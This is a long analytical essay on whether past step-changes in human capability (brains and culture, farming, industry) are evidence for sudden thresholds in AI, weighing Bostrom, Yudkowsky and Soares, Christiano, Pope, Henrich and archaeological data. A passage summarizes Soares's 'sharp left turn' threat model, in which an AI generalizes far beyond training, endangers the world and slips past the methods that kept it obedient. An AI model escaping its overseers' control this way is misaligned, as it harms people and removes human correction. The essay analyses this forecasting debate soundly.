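# Past step-changes in human capability as evidence for thresholds in AI

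## The argument from past transitions to AI

For most of their existence, humans lived in small foraging bands, and their numbers and skills grew too slowly for anyone alive to notice. Farming began roughly ten thousand years ago, and large-scale industry about two hundred and fifty years ago. Writers who look at history over this span often describe a few great transitions: the emergence of humans with language and accumulated culture, the adoption of farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters treat these transitions as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that human capability has leapt before and could leap again once machines do most of the thinking that people now do. If it did, a forecast that simply extends the growth of recent decades would be far too low.

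Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Human capability has risen mostly in a few large steps, with long periods of slow change between them.
2. Each step came after some input (brain size, say, or population) passed a threshold, a value beyond which further increases had effects out of proportion to their size.
3. AI ability may pass a threshold of the same kind.
4. So trends from before the crossing, however steady, may be a poor guide to what comes after it.

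As it stands, this argument supports only the conclusion that a sharp change is possible, even if the trend has been steady. To argue that a sharp change is likely, people would need to expand on premise 2 by explaining what the threshold was in each past case and what corresponds to it in AI. Most people who draw the comparison say little about either.

### How writers use the argument

The best-known version of the argument opens Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom traces the human lead over other apes to fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation, which produced a great leap in thinking ability. This amounts to a threshold claim, though Bostrom does not call it one. The book describes a different mechanism for farming, in which more people had more ideas, denser settlement spread those ideas faster, and some people could specialise.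 Such a feedback loop can speed up growth without any threshold. Bostrom adds that another step as large as the last two would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks, a figure from the economist Robin Hanson's model of history as a series of growth modes.

Bostrom writes in the chapter's introduction, "We do not place much weight on this observation," and the book's case rests on other grounds. One is the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. That suggestion does not depend on past transitions such as the adoption of farming. An online *Superintelligence Reading Group* summarized the historical passage as a short chain of steps. It also used history only to show that large changes in the growth rate are plausible.

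Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, relies more heavily on the pattern. Crawford's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* counts three modes of production so far. World output grew by under 0.01% a year while people foraged, by less than 1% once they farmed, and by between 1% and 10% after they industrialised. Crawford infers that a fourth mode would bring sustained double-digit growth, and calls AI "the best candidate" for the technology that would start it. Crawford offers something like a mechanism. Land limited what farmers could produce, industry escaped that limit but still needed workers, and AI might remove the need for workers. But Crawford thinks the change will probably take decades to reach most of the economy, because for now people have to fit AI to each new use at human speed.

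The Stanford historian Ian Morris divides the past in much the same way. He sorts societies by how they capture energy, into foraging, farming and fossil-fuel stages, according to The Human Journey's account of his book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Morris has also built an index of social development, which rose by about 900 points between the last ice age and the present. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that projecting recent rates of increase forward a century gives something like 5,000 points. He called that result mind-boggling, and also pointed out that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries. Morris said other historians had mixed reactions to the exercise.

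Another version of the argument does not rely on steps. *This Can't Go On*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares two charts of the world economy that use the same data. The chart that starts in 1950 looks like a straight line, while the one that starts in 5000 BC curves upward ever more steeply. Karnofsky concludes that even faster growth "would arguably be right on trend". He also calculates that at 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and that after 8,200 years it would be some 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's pace must therefore end, in stagnation, explosion or collapse. The arithmetic is sound, but it rules out continued growth only over thousands of years. Another century at 2% would make the economy about seven times larger, which breaks no physical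 limit, so the calculation provides very little evidence about what AI will do in the next few decades.

Some people cite the Industrial Revolution mainly to convey how large a change they expect from AI, rather than as a reason to expect it. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century (McDowell, 2026). He didn't say how he was measuring impact. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, including the historian Niall Ferguson, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*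 (2026). One of the organisers, the economist Anton Korinek, added that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have a few years to adapt to AI.

### A jump, a faster rate and a threshold

The word "step" covers at least three different claims here, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for another.

Sometimes "step-change" means a jump in level. For example, an invention might double the output of an economy almost at once, with growth at 1% a year both before and after. One or two centuries later, the economy would still be twice as large as it would have been without the invention.

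A lasting rise in the growth rate, by contrast, has little effect at first but compounds. If the same economy moves from 1% to 2% growth, its output is 102 units instead of 101 after one year, and 724 instead of 270 after a century. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris for 80,000 Hours, calculated that a century of 3.5% annual growth would multiply the present world economy about thirtyfold, while 10.5% growth would multiply it about 22,000-fold.

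The time an economy takes to add a fixed amount of output depends on both its growth rate and its size. Bostrom writes that early humans took about a million years to add enough productive capacity to feed another million people, that the same addition took two centuries by 5000 BC, and that it now takes ninety minutes. Part of that speedup comes from faster growth and part comes only from a larger economy. At a steady 2% a year, an economy of 100 units takes six months to add one unit, while an economy of 1,000 units takes about eighteen days.

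A threshold is a claim about how an effect depends on an input, not on time. Suppose each invention prompts, on average, 0.8 further inventions. A first batch of 100 then leads to 80 more, then 64, and so on, for a total of 500. At an average of 0.9, the total is 1,000. At 1.0, the chain never dies out and the total has no limit. The two increases in the average are the same size, but someone who had seen only the total rise from 500 to 1,000 would not guess the effect of the second. This intuition underlies the argument from past transitions to AI. The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because how sudden the change seems depends on how quickly the input moves. If the average took a thousand years to rise from 0.9 to 1.0, the people living through the crossing would see nothing sudden.

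Some authors use "threshold" for something weaker. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) treat AI as the third transition after farming and industry, though they think writing is a closer parallel than the steam engine. They define a productivity revolution as the point where AI multiplies the productivity of human thinking by more than a chosen factor. Nothing special happens at that point in their equations. If the factor is 2, a rise from 1.9 to 2.1 counts as a revolution and a rise from 1.7 to 1.9 does not, although both add the same amount of output.

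AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what precautions a company will take and when, use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability that triggers safeguards. A company might decide, for instance, that a model able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon needs tighter security before release. The company chooses the threshold, and a model can cross it while improving at the same pace as the year before. Crossing such a threshold is therefore no sign that AI's effects are about to accelerate. A threshold in the historical sense could also lie at a level of ability that no framework mentions.

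### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same (about 70 divided by the annual percentage rate, in years). In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. If *Y* is the size of the economy, exponential growth follows d*Y*/d*t* = *gY*, where *g* is the fixed growth rate. The simplest hyperbolic rule is d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*², where *a* is a constant, which makes the growth rate proportional to *Y*. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. In the table, both kinds of growth start with a doubling time of 100 years.

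| Size of economy | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 8 to 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |

The hyperbolic doubling times add up to 200 years, and at year 200 the formula reaches infinity. No real economy can become infinitely large, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before its final date, though the formula doesn't determine when.

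Hyperbolic growth is a problem for premise 2. Someone who recorded the hyperbolic economy for its first fifty years would see growth of a little over half a percent a year, extend it, and predict a size of about 3 at year 190, when the true figure would be 20. Extending the gradual trend gives a badly wrong forecast even though the economy follows one unchanging rule and crosses no threshold. Writers who fit a single accelerating curve to all of history, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil does, can thus reach the argument's conclusion without premise 2, but they then have no reason to look for a particular level of AI ability at which things change.

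### The choice of measure

Whether the past contains step-changes, and when they occurred, depends a good deal on the measure used. Population is the simplest measure of human influence. World product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, seems more complete, but researchers infer it from population for early periods, so agreement between the two in those periods isn't independent evidence of a step-change.

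Morris prefers energy as his measure, meaning all the food, fuel and raw material that a society captures per person per day. The estimates for early periods are rough because they draw on archaeology, written records and observation of more recent societies. The figures below are for the most developed part of the West, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Period | Kilocalories per person per day, start to end | Implied doubling time |
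|---|---|---|
| 14,000–6000 BCE | 4,000 to 7,000 | 9,900 years |
| 6000–3000 BCE | 7,000 to 12,000 | 3,900 years |
| 3000 BCE–1 CE | 12,000 to 31,000 | 2,200 years |
| 1–1500 CE | 31,000 to 27,000 | none (decline) |
| 1500–1800 | 27,000 to 38,000 | 610 years |
| 1800–1900 | 38,000 to 92,000 | 78 years |
| 1900–2000 | 92,000 to 230,000 | 76 years |

The industrial step is clear, since the doubling time falls about eightfold around 1800. The farming step is much harder to find. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, dates the accelerations to plough agriculture around 6000 BCE, the first governments around 3000 BCE, intercontinental trade around 1600 and fossil fuels around 1800. That is four accelerations, where the usual account has two steps. On these figures, growth was barely faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

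The early step comes at a different time when measured by world product. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that world product doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and found no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. That looks like a sharp break at the start of farming, although Kokotajlo warns that the records are sparse. In the same series, world product also doubled between 1300 and 1600, well before industrialization, but some of that growth was recovery from a decline between 1100 and 1300.

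The economic historian Gregory Clark holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE. If so, living standards have had only one step-change in all of history. Morris calls this view wrong but accepts part of the evidence for it. Skeletons suggest that diets and health were typically no better in Columbus's day than in 4000 BCE, but Morris estimates that houses and household goods roughly tripled. Political scale grew far more than incomes did. The largest states held thirty times as many people in 1350 CE as in 1000 BCE, while over the same period average incomes rose by less than half and then partly fell back.

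The same data can appear to contain a step or not, depending on the period plotted. When Morris plots energy capture from 4000 BCE to 1492 CE, the line climbs, with interruptions. On a chart extended to 2000 CE, that climb looks almost flat, and the line seems to make a single sharp turn upward around 1800.

The choice matters most for forecasts about AI, which usually concern world product. Before industrialization, growth in world product mostly meant more people living at about the same standard. The growth that forecasters expect from AI would come from machines, without a matching rise in population, and the long record before 1800 contains hardly any precedent for that.

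## From apes to humans: brains and accumulated culture

The earliest great transition happened long before anyone kept economic records, so writers who use it as evidence about AI compare brains and achievements instead of growth rates. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have walked on the Moon and could clear the patches of African forest where chimpanzees survive. These writers argue that if such a small difference in brains could matter so much, a modest gain in AI could have an equally large effect.

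### The argument from brain size

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have made this comparison most forcefully. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they liken the emergence of humans to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or runs away depending on whether each neutron leads to slightly less or slightly more than one other. A little extra uranium is enough to start a runaway reaction, though the underlying physics stays the same. They think something similar happened to our ancestors, whose brains grew slightly bigger and better at each step until a huge gap in ability opened up. In another supplement, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they add that the dividing line would have been hard to find just by looking at the brains.

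They do not claim to know what the threshold was. It may have been language, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that worked only once each was good enough. They therefore cannot say how far AI is from its own threshold. A model three or four times larger might cross it, or crossing it might take a new design and a decade of research. They also allow that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. Given these concessions, the human case is evidence that thresholds can exist, but it doesn't help locate one.

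The factor of four means little by itself. According to the same supplement, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and GPT-4, four years later, had roughly 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is about five quadruplings. The models got much better along the way, but no single quadrupling brought a change as sharp as the difference between apes and humans.

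In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the sudden version of the argument the "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI system will start to work well far outside the situations it trained on, master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and endanger the whole world, while the methods that kept it obedient stop working. Nobody would need to train it for its most impressive feats, just as natural selection never bred humans for rocket engineering. As evidence that abilities can leap this way, Soares points to airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, on which humans with machines far outperform other animals. He lists some common replies, including that culture made the difference, but declines to argue with them in the essay.

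In his earlier *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave brain size much less credit. He wrote that the fourfold difference "tells us very little", because most of what separates humans from chimpanzees almost certainly lies in the brain's algorithms for processing information. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

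Yudkowsky drew a narrower conclusion from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain and leave more energy for, say, the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better processing must have raised the benefit of extra brain tissue, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. This is decent evidence that the returns to intelligence did not fall off sharply on the way to humans, but it is not evidence of a threshold, because returns can stay high without jumping. Yudkowsky also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that selection for size had weakened. He concluded about computing power in AI that "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed".

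### Counting neurons

Brain size is a crude measure because some animals fit far more neurons into the same volume than others. In the 2000s the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, a review of the genetics. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons. The share of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most complex thought, is also as expected, so only the total number is remarkable. The researchers suggest that human ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that constrains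 the brains of other apes.

These findings support part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, since they show that the human brain is a larger version of the usual primate brain. But the total number of neurons cannot be the input that matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5% are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. Humans do lead elephants on this cortical count, but if researchers adopt a measure because humans score well on it, a high human score is weak evidence that crossing some threshold on that measure made us powerful.

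Differences between people also cast doubt on the idea that ability rises steeply with the number of neurons alone. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a recent review, covers three studies that counted cortical neurons in adults. The counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion in one study, 14.7 to 32 billion in another and 7.2 to 14.4 billion in the third. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others, while humans as a whole have about three times as many as chimpanzees. If the number of neurons alone had such a steep effect, some adults would differ from each other in ability nearly as much as people differ from apes. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the mathematician John von Neumann, who far outproduced other scientists without a brain even twice the normal size.

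Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Fossil skulls show brains of roughly modern size by about 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* first appears. The table gives approximate dates for some later developments and the share of our species' existence that had passed before each one.

| Development | Years ago | Share of our species' existence already past |
|---|---|---|
| Main spread out of Africa | 55,000 | 82% |
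| Farming | 12,000 | 96% |
| Writing | 6,000 | 98% |
| Large-scale industry | 250 | 99.9% |

The airspeed and altitude records that Soares cites belong in the last row. People barely flew before the balloon flights of 1783, so for almost all of our species' existence, people had human brains but could not fly faster or higher than birds.

Human capability had already grown before farming. By 12,000 years ago, foragers lived on every continent except Antarctica, including in deserts and on Arctic coasts, and probably numbered a few million. No other ape has done anything comparable. Yudkowsky and Soares can also fairly reply that 300,000 years is short on the timescale of evolution. But brain size did not increase for most of this period, so something else must have taken humans from foraging to flight. Most critics of the comparison think it was culture.

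### Selection for other abilities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered an influential reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees were not mainly selected for making tools, doing science or building up culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three, but that did not spread because they did little for an individual's survival. When conditions changed and these abilities began to help individuals survive, they could improve very quickly. Christiano adds that much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals. AI developers, by contrast, aim for usefulness throughout, so they should find the simple improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise steadily.

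This explains how a smooth process can produce a sudden jump in something it was not optimizing for. If Christiano is right, humans are poor evidence for a jump in AI's usefulness, though an ability that no developer measures could still jump suddenly. The progress he expects is steady only compared with such a jump. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) that Christiano's scenario is still much faster than any mainstream forecast.

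Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims and doubts both. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about a 30% chance that humans will keep finding all the simple but powerful changes to AI. Ngo calls these numbers very rough and does not multiply them, but if the two claims were independent, Christiano's reply would have about a 15% chance of holding.

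On the first claim, Ngo considers the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal that copies badly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes along a chain of about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the chain is about twenty learners long, and at 99% about a hundred. Small gains in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly useful, even under constant selection. Ngo thinks it slightly more likely that selection didn't favour cultural skills, as Christiano says. Language needs a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker. But other forms of cooperation overcame such obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives.

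Ngo's doubts about the second claim seem stronger. Researchers can overlook a good idea for decades, as many did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in 1969. Developers also can't always train for what they want, so they often train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that wider ability follows, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. To that extent, AI development resembles natural selection more than Christiano allows. But doubts about his reply are not a positive reason to expect a jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a large jump near human-level AI and found none that raised its estimate above the very low rate for technologies in general.

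### Knowledge passed between generations

The other main reply is that humans gained their power by accumulating what they learned, and that a species can only start doing this once. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) names two such changes, the start of symbolic language and the start of technology that each generation improves. Physicists can still refine their predictions of planetary positions, but humans can't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Vinding adds that early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science as people do now, but no culture from which to learn it. He concludes that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a bad guide to what a better brain, or a better AI, would achieve on its own.

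Yudkowsky had raised and answered this objection himself in 2013. Even if communication is a one-time threshold, he wrote, humans may be only 1% of the way past it, since we can't transfer a complete skill or make thousands of copies of a gifted person, as AI systems might. He acknowledged that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter more than going from a little to nearly all, which would weaken this answer. But in that case the printing press should have mattered much less than speech or writing, and the history after its invention suggests otherwise. Yudkowsky said he was extremely sceptical that we have already passed all the big thresholds, but admitted that claims about one-time gains "seem hard to falsify or confirm by staring at raw growth records".

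Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made the objection more precise by asking how much learning was going to waste before culture began. The essay won first prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran for work on AI. In most animals, Pope argues, what an individual learns dies with it, and only genetic change carries over. Yet brains learn much faster than genes change. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, during which the genes take a single step. Even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. (This assumes that an adjustment in one brain is worth as much as a step of natural selection, which nobody has measured, so the figure is only an illustration.)

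Pope then argues that AI development has no such reserve, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than into millions of short-lived learners whose knowledge is lost. In his view, if we understand why humans leapt ahead, and that cause is missing in AI, we should not use human evolution as evidence about AI at all. He still thinks AI could take off quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance.

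Replies to Pope mostly disputed that "if". *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (Jan Kulveit, 2023) points out that animals already pass on a good deal of what they acquire. Young animals imitate their parents, beavers leave dams behind, and about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. Since animals could already learn from one another, it would be odd for evolution to have missed a huge gain from more such learning for so long. Kulveit suspects that something else changed first and made extra learning worth passing on, or that culture began to evolve in its own right, with ideas competing and spreading across many brains. In that case a small discovery might have set off a large change, and AI could conceivably make a similar discovery. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's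 Evolution Provides No Evidence* instead disputes Pope's conclusion, arguing that explaining one historical case doesn't make it worthless as evidence, and that if it did, forecasters would have to discard nearly every comparison they use.

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks Pope describes only part of what culture does. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes says that progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those without limit. Byrnes wrote that language models share ideas very well, but that the public models of early 2025 could not lastingly pick out the good ones, because any correction a model made disappeared when the conversation ended, whereas a person can correct a belief permanently. Byrnes expects a large change once AI can do all three. Proof-checking software can replace human judgement in mathematics, so AI's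 success at proving theorems is weaker evidence of how well it will do in law or military strategy. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also argues that the human brain shows there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that researchers have yet to discover.

So if Pope is right about what caused the human leap, he has probably shown that the same cause will not produce a similar leap in AI. Kulveit gives good reasons to doubt that anyone has identified the cause correctly. Archaeology can test part of Pope's account. If knowledge began to grow 100,000 times faster than genes could change, the tools people left behind should show a sharp break.

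### The archaeological record

Many archaeologists once thought they had found that break at about 50,000 years ago. In Europe, cave paintings, carved figures, ornaments, bone points and long stone blades appear within a fairly short span. Some researchers called this the "human revolution", and a few proposed that a genetic change affecting language or thought had caused it.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea of a sudden revolution in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They showed that blades, bone tools, pigments, long-distance exchange and other supposed signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different sites and times. The change looked sudden because archaeologists had concentrated on Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late, already with many of these skills.

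McBrearty and Brooks described a gradual build-up of modern behaviours in Africa. In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will found a less orderly pattern, in which innovations appear in one region, last for a while and vanish, then turn up elsewhere in different combinations. They write that decades of research have failed to find any threshold at which a full set of modern behaviours arrives. They also see no link to a change in the brain, and think people with similar abilities did different things in different places.

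The oldest signs of accumulated culture are much older than 50,000 years. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates them to between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when toolmakers began to produce things that are very hard to learn to make by watching, such as spears with stone points glued to the shaft. Some of the adhesives needed careful heating (*The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*). Toolmakers of the same period also learned the Levallois method, shaping a stone with many small blows until one last blow released a finished tool. Archaeologists at Jaljulia in Israel interpret some handaxes found there as early steps towards such methods (*Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, 2025).

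In a 2024 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to date the start of accumulated culture. They counted the steps needed to make stone tools found at 57 sites spanning 3.3 million years. For comparison, they also counted the steps needed without accumulated culture, using tools made by other primates, tools made by untrained volunteers, and stones flaked at random. These took between one and six steps.

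| Period (years ago) | Steps needed to make the tools |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 |

The rise in the complexity of stone tools is the nearest thing to a threshold in the archaeological record. For well over two million years, toolmakers made little that an individual could not have worked out alone, and then complexity rose well beyond that range. But the rise took hundreds of thousands of years and began before our species existed. It also overlapped with the last stretch of brain growth, so we can't tell from it whether brains or culture led. Each may have driven the other. Studies cited in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* found that making the more advanced handaxes activates brain regions linked to language, and that training in the craft alters connections between parts of the cortex.

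The dates are awkward for Pope's account. If people were accumulating culture 600,000 years ago, they took nearly all the time since then to reach farming. Culture may well change faster than genes, but it evidently needed something more, perhaps a larger population, before it could transform human life.

### Henrich's population threshold

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed the clearest threshold in this literature in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, a few get close, and occasionally someone does better. The most common result is α below the original, and β measures how widely results vary. The model assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, skewed so that unusually good results are more common than unusually bad ones.

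Two facts about this curve produce the threshold:

- The average copy falls short of the original by α − βε, where ε is about 0.577, a constant that comes from the shape of the curve.
- The best of *N* copies beats the average copy by β ln *N*, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

The next generation copies that best person. The average change in skill per generation is therefore the best learner's lead minus the average loss, or −α + β(ε + ln *N*). Skill grows only when this is positive, which requires *N* to be above *N*\* = exp(α/β − ε). If α is seven times β, the threshold is just over 615 learners. The table shows this case with β set to 1.

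| Number of learners | Best learner's lead over the average | Average loss in copying | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 6.42 | −1.82 |
| 600 | 6.40 | 6.42 | −0.03 |
| 650 | 6.48 | 6.42 | +0.05 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.42 | +0.48 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 6.42 | +2.79 |

In Henrich's model, a group of 600 would lose 26 units of skill over a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, while a group of 650 would gain 54. There is a threshold between these sizes, but the change per generation is too small for anyone living near it to notice. Gains above the threshold are also modest, since making the population ten times larger adds only 2.3 units per generation. For growth to speed up much, better skills would also have to feed more people, who would then improve the skills further, and the model does not include that loop.

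Each skill also has its own threshold. If α is nine times β, which would suit a harder craft, skill grows only above about 4,550 learners. A growing population would cross many of these thresholds one after another, so its technology as a whole could improve gradually even though each skill had a sharp threshold. A population that shrank or split up would lose its hardest skills first. This pattern of gradual gains and losses fits the patchy African record better than a single revolution does.

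Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and Henrich argued that they had too few people left to learn from. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in *Science* in 2009 to many small groups that exchange members. They found that contact between groups helps maintain skills much as a larger population does. They also estimated from genetic data that Europe around 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa was when signs of modern behaviour first appeared there. On their account, living closer together was enough to produce modern behaviour in this period, without any change in people's brains.

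Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed both models in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). The models assume that learners can find and copy the most skilled person, but studies of foraging societies suggest that children learn mainly from parents and other relatives. If each child copies a parent, a larger population no longer supplies better teachers, and most of the effect disappears. Vaesen and colleagues also found no dependable link between population size and tool complexity among recent foragers, and they considered estimates of ancient populations too uncertain to support the argument for earlier periods. Henrich and several co-authors replied that the relevant number is how many people can learn from one another, which may differ from the size of any one group. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since archaeologists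 can rarely tell who was learning from whom 100,000 years ago.

The effect of population size also depends on how researchers define complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures it by how much the parts of a technique depend on each other. Early stone flaking, for example, has four nested levels of action, and a later method that prepares the stone before striking it has six. In models that used this definition, population size mattered much less. Experiments give the theory some support, because larger groups are better at maintaining a complicated technique. But *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that those experiments test whether groups can maintain a technique, not whether larger groups go on to develop more complex ones.

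Henrich's model shows how a population threshold could arise, but the evidence that one shaped prehistory is weak. Copying a trained AI model loses nothing, so α in the formula is close to zero and *N*\* falls to about 0.56, less than a single learner. AI systems that copy one another would therefore start above the threshold. Adding more copies would still bring only slowly growing returns, although each generation of learning could take hours instead of the decades it takes humans.

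## The adoption of farming

At the end of the last ice age, everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Over the next several thousand years, people in many parts of the world began to plant crops and keep animals, and most of their descendants came to depend on farming. This is the earliest great transition for which researchers can estimate growth rates. Some estimates show a sharp acceleration when farming began, and others show none.

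### A slow start in many places

People invented farming many times. *The Prehistory of Potyviruses* (2008), a study of viruses that infect crops, counts at least nine regions where it began independently, each with its own plants and animals. A 2025 review, *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, counts a dozen.

Farming probably began earliest in the Near East. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) describes archaeological evidence from the foothills of the Zagros Mountains. About 11,000 years ago, people there gathered wild seeds, probably from the ancestors of wheat and barley, and hunted wild sheep and goats. Two thousand years later, the villagers of Jarmo grew early domesticated wheat and barley and processed the grain with much the same tools the gatherers had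 used.

Domestication changes a plant or animal in ways that make it more useful to people. Domesticated grasses, for example, hold their ripe seeds until harvest instead of scattering them as wild grasses do. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) dates the domestication of millet in northern China to about 8300 to 4300 BC, and estimates that it raised the yield of foxtail millet by 1,180% and of broomcorn millet by 546%. Even the larger gain averages only about 0.06% a year over those four thousand years, too little for any farmer to have noticed. People also kept gathering wild food for most of that time. *Macro-Process of Past Plant Subsistence from the Upper Paleolithic to Middle Neolithic* finds that farming became the main source of plant food in China only between 6,000 and 5,000 years ago.

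Farming eventually had a large effect on population. Before 5000 BC the biggest settlements in northern China covered 10 to 12 hectares. By about 4000 BC they covered 15 to 70 hectares, and by 2500–2000 BC a few covered hundreds. Stevens and colleagues assume about fifty people per hectare, which implies that the largest settlement grew from about 600 people to 10,000 or more. Most of this growth came after domestication, several thousand years after people first planted millet.

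### A threshold in the climate

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argue that nobody farmed earlier because farming was impossible in the last glacial period, and that it became compulsory in the long run once that period ended. Greenland ice cores show that the glacial climate swung between warmer and colder spells lasting from a decade to a thousand years. Sea temperatures off California varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm and stable period that began about 11,600 years ago. People need many generations to build a way of life around a few plants, and in the glacial period the climate would have changed before they got far.

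On this view, farming became compulsory because it feeds more people from the same land. Groups that took it up grew larger and put pressure on their neighbours, who had to farm too, move away or give up their land. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet.

Glacial air also held less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. *Uncooling the planet* (2025) puts the level at 180 to 200 parts per million at the coldest times, when wild cereals would have yielded little, and about 270 after the ice retreated. Yields may have risen smoothly with carbon dioxide and still produced a threshold, where growing food became more worthwhile than gathering it. This is a more convincing threshold than any proposed for brain size, and it has a fairly natural counterpart in AI, the point where a machine can do a job more cheaply than a person. But change was slow after it was crossed. Richerson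 and colleagues calculate that populations could always grow fast enough to fill the land, so the pace depended on how quickly people invented better ways to farm and organise themselves, which took thousands of years.

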